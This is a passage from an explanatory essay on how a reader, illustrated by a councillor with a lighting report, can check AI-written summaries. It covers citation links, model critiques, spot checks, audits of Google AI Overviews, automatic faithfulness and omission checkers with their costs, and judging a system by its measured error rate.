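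People seem to respond to signs of doubt. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz describes an experiment by Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an answer. Nearly 90 per cent trusted the answer when those words expressed certainty, while about 90 per cent chose to look it up themselves when they expressed doubt. If highlights affect readers as strongly, readers may also skip whatever isn't highlighted, so an error the highlights miss could become harder to find than it would be without them.

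*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* argues that readers also need to know how a supported claim relates to its source. A reader can check a restatement at a glance, but checking a conclusion drawn from the source takes some thought. Labels that separate the two would let the councillor spend most of her 20 minutes on the conclusions.

### Summaries of summaries

In a long document, the evidence for one claim may lie in several places. A method tested at OpenAI produces intermediate summaries that a reader can use to trace a claim back to the text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole books, although the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Software cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised them one by one, with its earlier summaries as context. The software then joined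 several of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, for the model to summarise again, and the process repeated until a single summary remained.

The method was meant to make training affordable. People wrote and compared summaries for the model to learn from, and each example would have cost over 50 times as much if they had read an entire book for it. With the book divided up, they could judge one step by reading only the text that went into it. Wu and colleagues note that a reader can also trace a fairly isolated fact from the final summary back to the original text.

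The summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 per cent of books, and often left out important details or missed the broader context. In one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, a woman named Laura who has breast cancer appears with no explanation of why she matters.

Current models can read a 12,000-word report in one go, so they no longer need this procedure to write a summary, but it could still help people check one. Suppose the lighting report has 12 sections of equal length, each with its own 100-word summary. The councillor can read all 1,200 words of section summaries in five minutes. If the one on pavements mentions the broken hip, she will see that the final summary left it out. But if the section summary omits it too, she won't find it without reading the section. An error in a section summary is also hard to spot if it carries through,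 because the final summary will agree with it.

### Critiques written by models

With links and section summaries, readers still have to find the faults themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to point them out. Given a text, a question about it and a summary answering the question, the model wrote a criticism of the summary. The method relies on the same asymmetry Wei describes, since confirming an error someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it.

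People who saw these critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who didn't. The gain was the same for flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead. However, most of the texts were under 2,048 tokens, short enough to read in full, so the experiment is only weak evidence that critiques help people who want to avoid reading the source.

A critique can also point out an omission. One story in the study is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the last line reveals that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the video game. A reader can confirm this by reading the last line. The councillor could just as quickly confirm a critique that the summary leaves out the pedestrian's broken hip.

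A model may still fail to mention flaws that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell flawed summaries from good ones with how well they could explain the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller for larger models. Their critique model also produced a criticism even when the summary was perfect, so they needed a separate score to decide which critiques were worth showing.

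The model's instructions matter as well. A third group in the study by Irons and colleagues saw only a model's explanation of each answer, without the article or the paragraphs. The prompt told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. The participants believed that a different AI was checking the answers. They were the fastest group, at 25 seconds, but they accepted 87 per cent of the answers when only 70 per cent were right. By the same arithmetic as before, they caught only about 40 per cent of the errors. This is a good reason not to check a summary by asking a model to explain why it is correct, but it isn't evidence against critiques, because the model's job was to defend the answer.

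### Checking only some of the claims

The councillor could also save time by checking fewer claims. *LongEval* supports this for researchers who want to compare many summaries. Krishna and colleagues found that people agree more when they judge a summary in small pieces than when they rate it as a whole. The typical spread between annotators' scores fell from 14.0 to 7.8 on a 100-point scale. They then recalculated the results as if each annotator had judged only a random half of the pieces. The ranking of summaries stayed close to the full one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but the spread between annotators rose by 30 to 40 per cent.

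The councillor has one summary and wants to know whether it contains an error that matters, so a good ranking of many summaries isn't what she needs. Krishna and colleagues accepted that a partial check may fail when a summary has very few errors, but considered this unimportant because the systems of the time made so many.

Suppose one of the summary's 20 claims is unsupported. If she checks 10 at random, she has an even chance of finding it, and if she checks five, her chance is one in four. But if eight claims are unsupported, checking five will expose at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. A quick random check will therefore usually catch a summary that has gone badly wrong, but it can easily miss a single mistake. She can improve the check by choosing the claims her vote depends on, starting with the engineer's advice.

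### What a targeted check is worth

The delegation model that Huang and colleagues proposed can show when a cheaper but less thorough check pays. Suppose the councillor's targeted check takes 20 minutes and finds 60 per cent of bad summaries. Her stake is still 300 minutes and doing the work herself still takes 70. With *q* again standing for the chance that the summary is bad, the check is worth

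$$300\,(1 - q + 0.6 \times 0.95\,q) - 20 - 0.6 \times 70\,q = 280 - 171q$$

If *q* is the chance of a bad summary, trusting the summary is worth 300 − 300*q* minutes and reading the report is worth 215. The targeted check is therefore her best choice when *q* is between about 16 and 38 per cent. When *q* is about 28 per cent, trusting the summary and reading the report are worth the same, and the check is worth about 17 minutes more than either.

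Adding the targeted check to the earlier comparison of stakes gives these ranges.

| Stake in minutes | Trust the summary | Make a targeted check | Make a full check | Read the report herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | below 63% | never | never | above 63% |
| 300 | below 16% | 16% to 38% | never | above 38% |
| 600 | below 7% | 7% to 27% | never | above 27% |
| 3,600 | below 1% | 1% to 4% | 4% to 32% | above 32% |

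At a stake of 600, the targeted check replaces the full check entirely. At 3,600, it is best only within a narrow range, because the harm from missing 40 per cent of bad summaries outweighs the time saved. Good links are therefore most useful for decisions of moderate importance.

The result also depends on the detection rate, which is invented here. At a stake of 300, a check can be the best choice only if it takes less than about 61 minutes multiplied by its detection rate. The full check takes 60 minutes, which is over its limit of about 55 (0.9 times 61). A 20-minute check is within its limit if it finds at least a third of bad summaries.

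### When the cited passage does not support the claim

The councillor can finish in 20 minutes only if most of her links lead to the right passages. Some of the largest measurements of link accuracy cover AI Overviews, the AI-generated answers, with links to web pages, that Google shows above its search results. They answer questions using several pages instead of condensing one document, but a reader checks their claims the same way.

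A start-up called Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times* in October 2025 and February 2026, using 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test set of factual questions with a single short answer. The newspaper reported that accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent when Google replaced its Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3, in an article reprinted by The Indian Express as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

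Support from the linked pages was much weaker. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports results for 1,609 of the Gemini 3 answers. Oumi used its own judge model to compare each claim with the cited text, and only 67 per cent of the 4,876 claims had support. Of the answers, 39 per cent were correct and fully supported, and another 52 per cent were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim.

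Citations also seem to have supported answers less well as accuracy improved. On the 158 questions Oumi used to compare the two models, the share of answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 per cent. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives these figures as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's account they are shares of all 158. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, though the 158 questions may not be typical, because Oumi could use only those for which it had answers and citations from both models.

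Google rejected the study. A spokesperson told Ortiz that the study "uses one AI to grade another" on an old test full of errors, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for. Errors in the test would mainly affect the accuracy figures, since Oumi didn't need SimpleQA's answers to judge whether a passage supported a claim. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the original test are within about 3 per cent of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers.

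The other two objections do affect the figures on support. Oumi checked its judge model by hand, but the example Webb gives covers only 25 accurate answers. Sap called the point about unrepresentative questions "somewhat valid". SimpleQA contains only questions that had caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to hallucinate, so they are probably harder than most searches. Oumi also has an interest in the result, because it sells tools for building models like its judge.

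Oumi also compared each claim only with the linked fragment of the page. Other parts of the page may have supported the claim, so the study probably understates how much support the pages contain. But the fragment is the right thing to test for a targeted check, because it is what the reader sees when she follows the link.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an independent audit of 98,020 claims, found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0 per cent of them, a third of Oumi's rate. The two studies used different questions and standards of support, which could explain much of the gap. People also make citation errors. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on software for checking scientific manuscripts, cites a review of 15 studies that put the rate of quotation errors in scholarly papers at 14.5 per cent. In most of these errors, the source didn't support the statement, contradicted it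 or had nothing to do with it.

Failed links can make a check take longer as well as change its result. The annotators in *LongEval* had to search the whole source before they could confidently mark a piece as incorrect. The councillor could avoid this by disregarding any claim that its linked passage doesn't support. She would lose about two claims out of 20 at the audit's rate, which she might accept, but six or seven at Oumi's. Searching the report for support for those six or seven instead would make her targeted check almost a full one.

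### Links that nobody opens

A citation may also make a claim look reliable to someone who never opens the source. Ortiz says that footnotes make AI-generated answers more believable, but cites no experiment to show it. Irons and colleagues measured how much people trusted an AI's answers, but their results don't settle the question. People who saw retrieved paragraphs trusted the answers about as much as people who had the article (average ratings of 4.3 and 4.1 out of 7), and the model's explanations raised the rating to 5.4. However, the researchers excluded articles on which participants had opened too little of the supporting material, so the ratings apply to people who looked at the evidence and can't be used to estimate how often people would ignore it.

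Readers often don't open the links. The physicians in the trial by Verma and colleagues had summaries that cited the underlying notes, yet they answered most questions from the summary alone. This can be sensible when the stakes are low or the summaries are good, but readers may wrongly assume that a summary with links has already been checked. Printing the quotation directly under the claim would at least save them a click.

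### What no link can show

Every link starts from something in the summary, so no link leads to the broken hip, which the summary omits. Suppose half of all bad summaries mislead the councillor only through omissions, and her targeted check catches 90 per cent of the rest. The check then catches 45 per cent of all bad summaries, and it is her best choice only when the chance of a bad summary is between about 21 and 32 per cent.

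Omissions may be more common than that. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians, who reported 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in patient summaries. One physician complained that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant. In one of the hallucinations, the summary described a narrowed heart valve as moderate when the notes described it as severe. The counts include only the errors that the physicians chose to report, and the tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time. Newer models would avoid some of these failures.

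A coverage list is one possible remedy for omissions. Software can reverse the links from the summary's claims to the source and show how many claims depend on each part of the source. If the councillor sees that no claim draws on the section about pedestrian safety, she can read that section and find the hip injury that the summary left out. The list has to be coarse, because a list of every unused sentence would be almost as long as the report.

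Of the comments that Kahl and colleagues collected, 27 concerned technical limits such as the cap on tokens, including one about a summary that covered only two notes. A coverage list, which shows the notes a summary used, would have revealed that problem immediately. It might not have revealed the missing kidney transplant assessment, because the tool had summarised the note that mentioned it, and the list could show that note as used.

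The councillor could instead say in advance what she needs to know. Kahl and colleagues blame some of the omissions on using one prompt for both emergency and primary care doctors, who look for different things in a record. If she asks for a line on injuries and the summary says that the report mentions none, the omission becomes a claim she can check. No passage can prove it, so she would have to search the report for likely words, as nearly all the annotators in *LongEval* did. They found that searches worked well for names and less well for words with synonyms. A search for "injury" would miss the sentence about Mill Lane, which says only that a pedestrian "broke a hip".

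## The view that other models can do the checking

Even with a well-linked summary, the councillor still has 20 minutes of checking to do, and she won't find the broken hip by following the links. People who hold the third view would have another model compare the summary with its source. The model can go through all 12,000 words in seconds and applies the same test to every claim.

A model can also check more summaries than people could. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) needed examples of unfaithful summaries to train models on, so they had GPT-4o mark the unsupported words in 111,897 summaries of news articles and chats. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 1,865 hours.

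### Why a model might check better than it writes

The usual argument for having one language model check another's summary, even though both can make mistakes, is that checking is the narrower task. A model writing a summary has to choose a few facts out of thousands and put them into new words, while a model checking a claim only has to decide whether a passage supports it. In one chat that Huang, Yan and colleagues use as an example, Robert offers to pick up balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. A model's summary had Robert providing the address. A model can easily make that mistake while condensing a conversation, but the mistake stands out when the claim and the message are side by side.

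Wei's asymmetry also applies when software, rather than the reader, checks a summary for contradictions and additions. It applies much less to omissions, because deciding what the summary should have contained is most of the work of writing it. A checker may also misread the same sentence that the writer misread, especially if both are the same model.

Checkers differ in what they compare and in what their scores mean. To see how, suppose that each one tests the false claim that Eastmere's engineer advised fitting the lamps in the other 28 streets. (The scores in these examples are invented, apart from the word counts.)

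### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, was the standard score for machine-written summaries for many years. It measures how much of a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote, reappears in the machine's summary. For runs of *N* words,

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(c_R(g),\, c_S(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} c_R(g)}$$

where *g* stands for each different run of *N* words in the reference, and $c_R(g)$ and $c_S(g)$ count how often it occurs in the reference and in the summary.

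Suppose a council officer's reference summary reads "The town's engineer advised a second trial before fitting the lamps in the other 28 streets." The false claim "The town's engineer advised fitting the lamps in the other 28 streets" contains 12 of the reference's 16 words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.75. Counting pairs of adjacent words hardly helps, because 10 of the 15 pairs match. A faithful sentence in different words, "The engineer wanted winter results before any decision on the remaining roads", shares only four words and no pairs with the reference, so it scores 0.25 on single words and 0 on pairs.

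ROUGE fails as a test of faithfulness because it doesn't compare the summary with the source, and a few missing words can reverse the meaning with little effect on the score. The councillor can't use it anyway, because it requires a reference summary, which, as Lin and colleagues point out, is the document the model was asked to produce.

### Entailment models

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Researchers train entailment models on labelled pairs of texts, and the trained model gives a score *e*(*x*, *s*) for how likely text *x* is to entail sentence *s*. SummaC, published in 2022, applied such models to summaries. Its simplest version compares each summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the best match, and averages the results over the *m* sentences of the summary:

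$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i\, e(x_i, s_j)$$

The engineer's sentence in the report shares most of its important words with the false claim, but a good entailment model should still give the pair a low score, say 0.04. If the councillor's summary has 19 other sentences that score 0.95 each, the average is still 0.90, which hides the low score. Seeing the lowest scores would help her more than seeing the average.

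Comparing single sentences also misses support that is spread over several. The Eastmere report says that electricity use "in those streets" fell by 44 per cent, and only the sentence before it explains which streets and what had changed there. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes two later methods. AlignScore (2023) scores longer chunks of the source instead of sentences. MiniCheck (2024) trains on examples that GPT-4 produced, because people have labelled too few errors.

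The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, or HHEM, gives one score between 0 and 1. Vectara, which sells HHEM and uses it to rank language models, scores each summary as a whole and counts anything below 0.5 as hallucinated. An open version has only 110 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), so it needs very little computing power. If the Eastmere summary scored 0.3, the councillor would learn that something was probably wrong, but not where. She also couldn't read 0.3 as a 30 per cent chance that the summary is faithful, unless someone had compared HHEM's scores with labelled errors in documents like hers.

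### Questions in both directions

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers built several checkers that compare answers to questions. A model writes questions that the summary answers, then answers each one twice, from the summary and from the source. With $Q_S$ for the set of questions, and *m*(*q*) equal to 1 if the two answers to question *q* match and 0 if they don't, the score for faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{1}{|Q_S|}\sum_{q \in Q_S} m(q)$$

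For the claim about the engineer, a model might write the question "What did the engineer advise for the other 28 streets?" The summary's answer is "fitting the lamps" and the report's is "a second trial in winter before any decision", so the check catches the error. If the model instead writes "How many other streets did the engineer's advice concern?", both answers are 28 and the check misses the error.

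The same method can run in reverse to find omissions. A model writes a set of questions $Q_X$ from the source and tries to answer them from the summary. The score for coverage is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q_X} w(q)\, m(q)}{\sum_{q \in Q_X} w(q)}$$

where the weight *w*(*q*) is the importance of the question. "What injury did a pedestrian suffer on Mill Lane?" has an answer in the report and none in the summary, so this method can find the broken hip.

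The result depends almost entirely on how the questions are weighted. At one question for every 20 words, the lighting report would yield 600 questions, and a summary with 20 claims might answer 20 or 30 of them. Without weights, a missing answer about the broken hip would count no more than any of the other 550 or more unanswered questions, including those about the model number of the lamps and the date of the committee meeting.

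### Splitting the summary into claims

A sentence can be partly true, so many checkers first split the summary into separate claims. FActScore, from 2023, made this approach popular. A language model breaks the text into short statements, and a checker compares each one with a body of reference text. The score is the share of statements that the reference text supports. FActScore was designed for biographies, but the same method can be applied to a summary by using its source as the reference text. VeriFact, a medical successor from 2025, checks statements against the patient's record.

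60% of the short Eastmere summary's claims are unsupported, so it would score 0.4 if the checker made no mistakes. The list of verdicts is more useful to the councillor than the score, because it shows her that the claim about the engineer failed, and she can look up that claim in a minute.

Splitting can also introduce errors. Lin and colleagues decided against it because a model that breaks up clinical notes can drop or alter details. In the Eastmere summary, "Burglaries fell in 12 Eastmere streets after the town fitted new lamps" might become two claims, that burglaries fell in 12 streets and that the town fitted new lamps. Both are true, but neither includes the hint that the lamps caused the fall, so the checker can't assess it.

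Tamber and colleagues ran the same checkers on separate claims and on whole summaries. Large models such as GPT-4o agreed with human annotators somewhat more often when they judged the whole summary, so splitting a summary into claims isn't always worth the extra model calls.

### Judge models

A general language model can do any of this work from written instructions. G-Eval, a method from 2023, has a GPT model reason through the comparison step by step before it gives a score. Instead of taking the single likeliest score from 1 to 5, the original method weights each by its probability:

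$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p(k)$$

If the judge model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores of 1, 2 and 3 for the Eastmere summary, the weighted average is 2.2. Averaging separates summaries that would otherwise tie at 2, but 2.2 out of 5 means little to a reader who hasn't seen the scores of other summaries.

A rubric with named levels is easier to interpret. For *CARE*, a system for checking medical summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label each summary sentence five times, each time as supported, partly supported or unsupported. The software counted these labels as 1, 0.5 and 0 and averaged them. If the engineer's claim were labeled unsupported four times and partly supported once, its score would be 0.1.

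Some systems use several judge models, in case one favours its own writing. FACTS Grounding, a 2025 ranking of language models, combines the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tamber and colleagues combined judges by majority vote, but on their main test set the vote did no better than the best single judge.

They got a larger gain from examples. Their system, FaithJudge, shows the judge model up to nine other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the unsupported words, linked them to the source and labelled how serious they are. The judge model then assesses a new summary. With more examples, it found clearly more of the hallucinated summaries but also wrongly flagged slightly more of the good ones.

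For Eastmere, the examples might include another summary that described the engineer as enthusiastic about the lamps, with a note pointing to his advice about a second trial. Such examples would show the judge model where summaries of this report tend to go wrong. But nobody has annotated nine summaries of the lighting report, and if someone had, the councillor could read the best of them. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge to rank systems on a fixed set of articles, and it is useful for that.

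### Measuring how much the answers vary

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Semantic entropy, which researchers at Oxford introduced in 2023, measures this variation in meaning while ignoring differences in wording. To apply it to the claim about the engineer, software gives the model the report and has it answer "What did the engineer advise for the other 28 streets?" ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. In the simplest version, with $p_k$ as the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

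$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If six answers recommend a second trial, three recommend fitting the lamps and one recommends keeping the old lamps, *H* is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

A high value gives the councillor a reason to look up the engineer's advice. A low value is less informative because the formula doesn't compare the answers with the report, so a model that misreads the engineer's sentence the same way ten times also gets 0.

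Variation is also a weak indicator of omissions. Karkehabadi and colleagues adapted four measures of consistency or uncertainty to distinguish summaries that contained a given fact from summaries that lacked it. The measures scored between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

All these scores leave the reader to decide how low is too low. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a stated rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used one to delete doubtful claims from a model's output:

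1. People label every claim in *n* example outputs as right or wrong, and software gives each claim a confidence score.
2. For each example *i*, the software finds $r_i$, the lowest threshold from which upwards the claims that remain are all right.
3. The user picks an acceptable error rate *α*. The software sorts the $r_i$ and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold $\hat q$.
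4. From each new output, the software deletes every claim that scores below $\hat q$ and merges the rest.

The guarantee is

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is right}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10 per cent, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest of the 99 values. The new output's $r$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below $\hat q$ in 90 cases out of 100, and in those cases everything that survives is right.

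The argument assumes that the examples and the new output are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. In practice they need to come from the same system and the same mix of documents. Labelled summaries of planning applications wouldn't support a guarantee for a lighting report. The guarantee is also an average over many outputs. The councillor would know that about nine in ten filtered summaries are free of wrong claims, but not whether hers is one of them.

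Suppose the threshold is 0.7, and the claims about the engineer and the contented residents score 0.6 and 0.3, so the filter removes both. The overgeneralised claim about electricity scores 0.8 and stays, which makes this one of the failures that the guarantee allows. The summary no longer contradicts the engineer's advice, but it now omits that advice entirely, so the councillor can't tell that he wanted a second trial.

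Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to general questions, biographies and solutions to maths problems, using 50 examples of each, but they did not test it on summaries. They scored confidence in each claim by sampling five more outputs and counting how many contained it. Removing about half the claims raised the share of biographies without a wrong claim from about 25 to about 80 per cent. One biography kept only a man's dates, nationality and region, and the fact that he was a political activist. The guarantee allows even deeper cuts, because a text with no claims left has no errors.

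Later versions try to lose less of the original output. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct, which matters when one depends on another that the filter has removed. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) has the model generate outputs that meet the threshold instead of removing claims from a finished one. It reports more useful results than filtering, especially where claims depend heavily on one another.

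CARE keeps the summary intact and flags the doubtful sentences. It flags a sentence if its support score is at or below a threshold *λ*. On *n* labelled summaries, let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share with at least one hallucinated sentence that escapes the flags. CARE chooses the smallest *λ* for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 labelled summaries and an *α* of 15 per cent, the checker can let an error through in at most 14 of them. The chance that a new summary contains an unflagged hallucination is then at most 15 per cent, under an assumption like Mohri and Hashimoto's. The councillor would keep the sentence about the engineer, with a warning attached.

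Bedi and colleagues flagged between 8 and 24 per cent of summary sentences at this setting, depending on the kind of document. They used GPT-5 to label the examples, so strictly the guarantee covers what GPT-5 labels a hallucination. They checked its labels against those of two clinicians on 46 documents. A hospital could use clinicians' labels from the start. Few individual readers have labelled examples of either kind, so a guarantee like this has to come from whoever supplies the summaries.

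### Finding what is missing

CARE also works from the source to the summary, so it can look for omissions such as the broken hip. GPT-5-mini scores each source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it, and CARE shows the reader any sentence that scores high enough on importance and low enough on coverage. In the Eastmere report, the sentence about Mill Lane might score 0.8 for importance and 0 for coverage.

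CARE has to set the two thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the system missed between 19 and 50 per cent of the omissions, above the limit of 15 per cent. Their full method tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from the most permissive to the strictest, and stops at the first pair it can't certify. It then uses the certified pair that shows the reader the fewest sentences. With 95 per cent confidence, the average share of omissions it misses is within the limit.

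CARE doesn't yet spare the reader much reading on long documents. It showed 62 to 72 per cent of the source sentences when the sources were 7 to 13 times the length of the summary, compared with 26 to 29 per cent for short documents. At the higher rates, the councillor would have to read 7,400 to 8,700 words of the lighting report, which would take her more than half an hour. Her report is 40 times as long as its summary, so the share could be higher still. A reader who accepts a weaker guarantee can be shown fewer sentences.

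OmitEHR gets its sense of importance from past summaries instead of a judge model's opinion. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital admissions with summaries that clinicians had written, and had GPT-5-mini record which of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes each summary reflected. They then trained a much smaller model to predict this from a sentence's wording, its position, how often it recurs and what surrounds it. For a new admission, the small model ranks all the sentences by the predicted chance that a clinician would include them. A judge model looks for the top 100 in the summary and reports any that are absent:

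$$\mathcal{O} = \text{Top}_{100} \cap \{\, s : \text{coverage}(s) = 0 \,\}$$

A council with years of officers' briefings could train a similar model, but the model would learn the officers' habits along with their judgement. If past briefings rarely mentioned injuries, the pedestrian's hip injury would rank low and stay hidden.

COVERAGE-TRACE tests one fact at a time. Karkehabadi and colleagues change the fact in the source, leave the summary alone, and measure how much less likely the summary becomes. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability of the summary *S*, *X* for the original source and *X′* for the altered one,

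$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

If the report instead says that the pedestrian broke a wrist, a summary that mentions a broken hip becomes less predictable and Δ is large. A summary that never mentions the injury is hardly affected. Averaging over several replacements makes the result steadier, and the method separated summaries with and without a fact much better than the summary's plain likelihood did. But merely rewording the source also shifts the likelihood, and correcting for this removed most of the advantage. The user also has to name the fact in advance, and a councillor who knew to test for the broken hip could look for it in a 300-word summary herself.

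The next table shows what a good result from each method would tell her, and whether the method could alert her to the injury.

| Method | What a good result means | Can it reveal the broken hip? |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | The summary shares many words with a reference | Only if the reference mentions it |
| Entailment score | Some passage seems to support each sentence | No |
| Questions from the summary | Summary and source give the same answers | No |
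| Questions from the source | The summary answers the questions with most weight | Yes, if one asks about it |
| Share of supported claims | Most or all of the claims have support | No |
| Judge model | The summary meets the rubric | Only if the rubric covers missing content |
| Semantic entropy | The model gives the same answer each time | No |
| Conformal filtering | Few filtered outputs contain a wrong claim | No |
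| CARE's omission check | Few omissions stay hidden, on average | Yes, if it rates the injury as important |
| OmitEHR | The summary covers what past writers would include | Yes, if they included such injuries |
| COVERAGE-TRACE | The summary depends on a fact that the user named | Only if she names it |

### What automatic checking costs

The cost of checking a single summary hardly matters. OmitEHR costs between 3 and 13 US cents per summary and takes 18 to 20 seconds, about as long as GPT-4 took to write one in the test with simulated patient records. Using a judge model to rate the importance of every sentence instead costs about six times as much. Bedi and colleagues report that CARE cost 87 cents for their longest records, mostly for scoring importance, which used about 557,000 tokens per document.

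Checking 100,000 summaries a year would cost a hospital $87,000 with CARE and $3,000 to $13,000 with OmitEHR. The gap widens with longer records, because CARE scores every sentence while OmitEHR's judge model checks at most 100. Lin and colleagues report that health systems now track token spending and drop AI tools that cost more than they are worth.

Repeated sampling and debates between models can cost far more than the work they check. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) added one checking step to tasks such as coding, maths and following instructions. The step made tasks take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much. More expensive checks didn't reliably give better results, and some extra checks made the output worse. The tasks didn't include summaries, and having a judge model read a summary and its source once should be one of the cheaper checks.

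Cheaper checking models can leave the reader with more sentences to check. With GPT-5-mini as the judge model, CARE had to flag about 14 per cent of the sentences in two sets of medical summaries to meet the same 15 per cent limit. With a small entailment model, it had to flag 48 to 61 per cent. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers, it had to flag every sentence.

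False alarms therefore belong in the councillor's arithmetic. Suppose a checker takes two minutes of her time, finds 60 per cent of bad summaries and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound ones. If it flags her summary, she reads the report herself for 70 minutes, with her usual 95 per cent chance of success. At her stake of 300 minutes, and with *q* as the chance that the summary is bad, the checker improves on simply trusting the summary by

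$$215 \times 0.6\,q - 85 \times 0.1\,(1-q) - 2 = 137.5\,q - 10.5$$

minutes. The 215 is what she gains from catching a bad summary, and the 85 is what she loses when a false alarm sends her to the report for nothing. The checker is her best choice when *q* is between about 8 and 46 per cent, a wider range than the 16 to 38 per cent for a 20-minute targeted check with the same detection rate. If false alarms rise to 30 per cent, the range shrinks to between about 18 and 40 per cent, and most of the advantage over checking the links herself is gone. She can win much of it back if the checker shows her which claim failed and where to look, because a false alarm then costs her a minute or two instead of 70.

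## The view that a system should be trusted on its measured record

People who hold the fourth view would have the councillor test the system that writes the summaries instead of checking each one. A head of department doesn't reread the files behind every briefing from a colleague who has been right for years, and a manufacturer doesn't test every bolt from a trusted supplier. Neither expects every briefing or bolt to be perfect. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, doctors who rated the summaries found a significant omission in one written by a clinician.

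Manufacturers can quantify this kind of trust. The trade magazine Quality Digest describes a rule by which a buyer who tests 22 items without a failure can be 90 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of the supply is sound. Schenkelberg (2015), a reliability engineer, points out that buyers need the same reasoning to interpret a supplier's tests. The councillor can learn little from a software company's claim that its summaries are accurate unless she knows how many documents the company tested and whether they were like hers.

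She can also run the test herself. A full check takes her 60 minutes, too long to do for every summary, but she can check a sample and use the results to decide how far to trust the summaries she reads later.

### Measuring a system on one's own documents

The councillor lists the reports she received over the past year and has a computer pick 30 at random, because she would tend to choose the short or memorable ones. Before reading any summaries, she writes down that a serious error is anything that would mislead her on a vote, so that she isn't tempted to excuse the faults she finds. She then fully checks all 30 summaries, counts those with a serious error and computes an interval for the system's true rate of serious errors. The result applies only to the model, prompt and mix of documents she tested, so she has to repeat the test when any of them changes.

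Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, did something similar at UC Davis Health in California. They tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. The rating survey covered omissions, inventions, misreported parts of the conversation and bias, and the doctors scored each error's severity from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm). *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a protocol for testing discharge documents written for patients, also sets its error categories in advance.

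Nineteen of the 356 notes, or 5.3 per cent, had an error that the doctors scored 4 or 5. Errors scored 4 include a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when the plan didn't include it. About a third of the notes had some fault, so the error rate depends heavily on how serious a fault must be to count.

For a random sample of this size, the 95 per cent interval would be about 3 to 8 per cent. But the doctors were volunteers who rated notes of their own visits, from only two days each, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes the project team had requested. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that all this could bias the result, and the interval doesn't account for such bias.

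### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose the councillor finds no serious errors in her 30 summaries. If the system's true rate of bad summaries is *π*, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is $(1-\pi)^n$. The upper 95 per cent bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for small trials of medical treatments:

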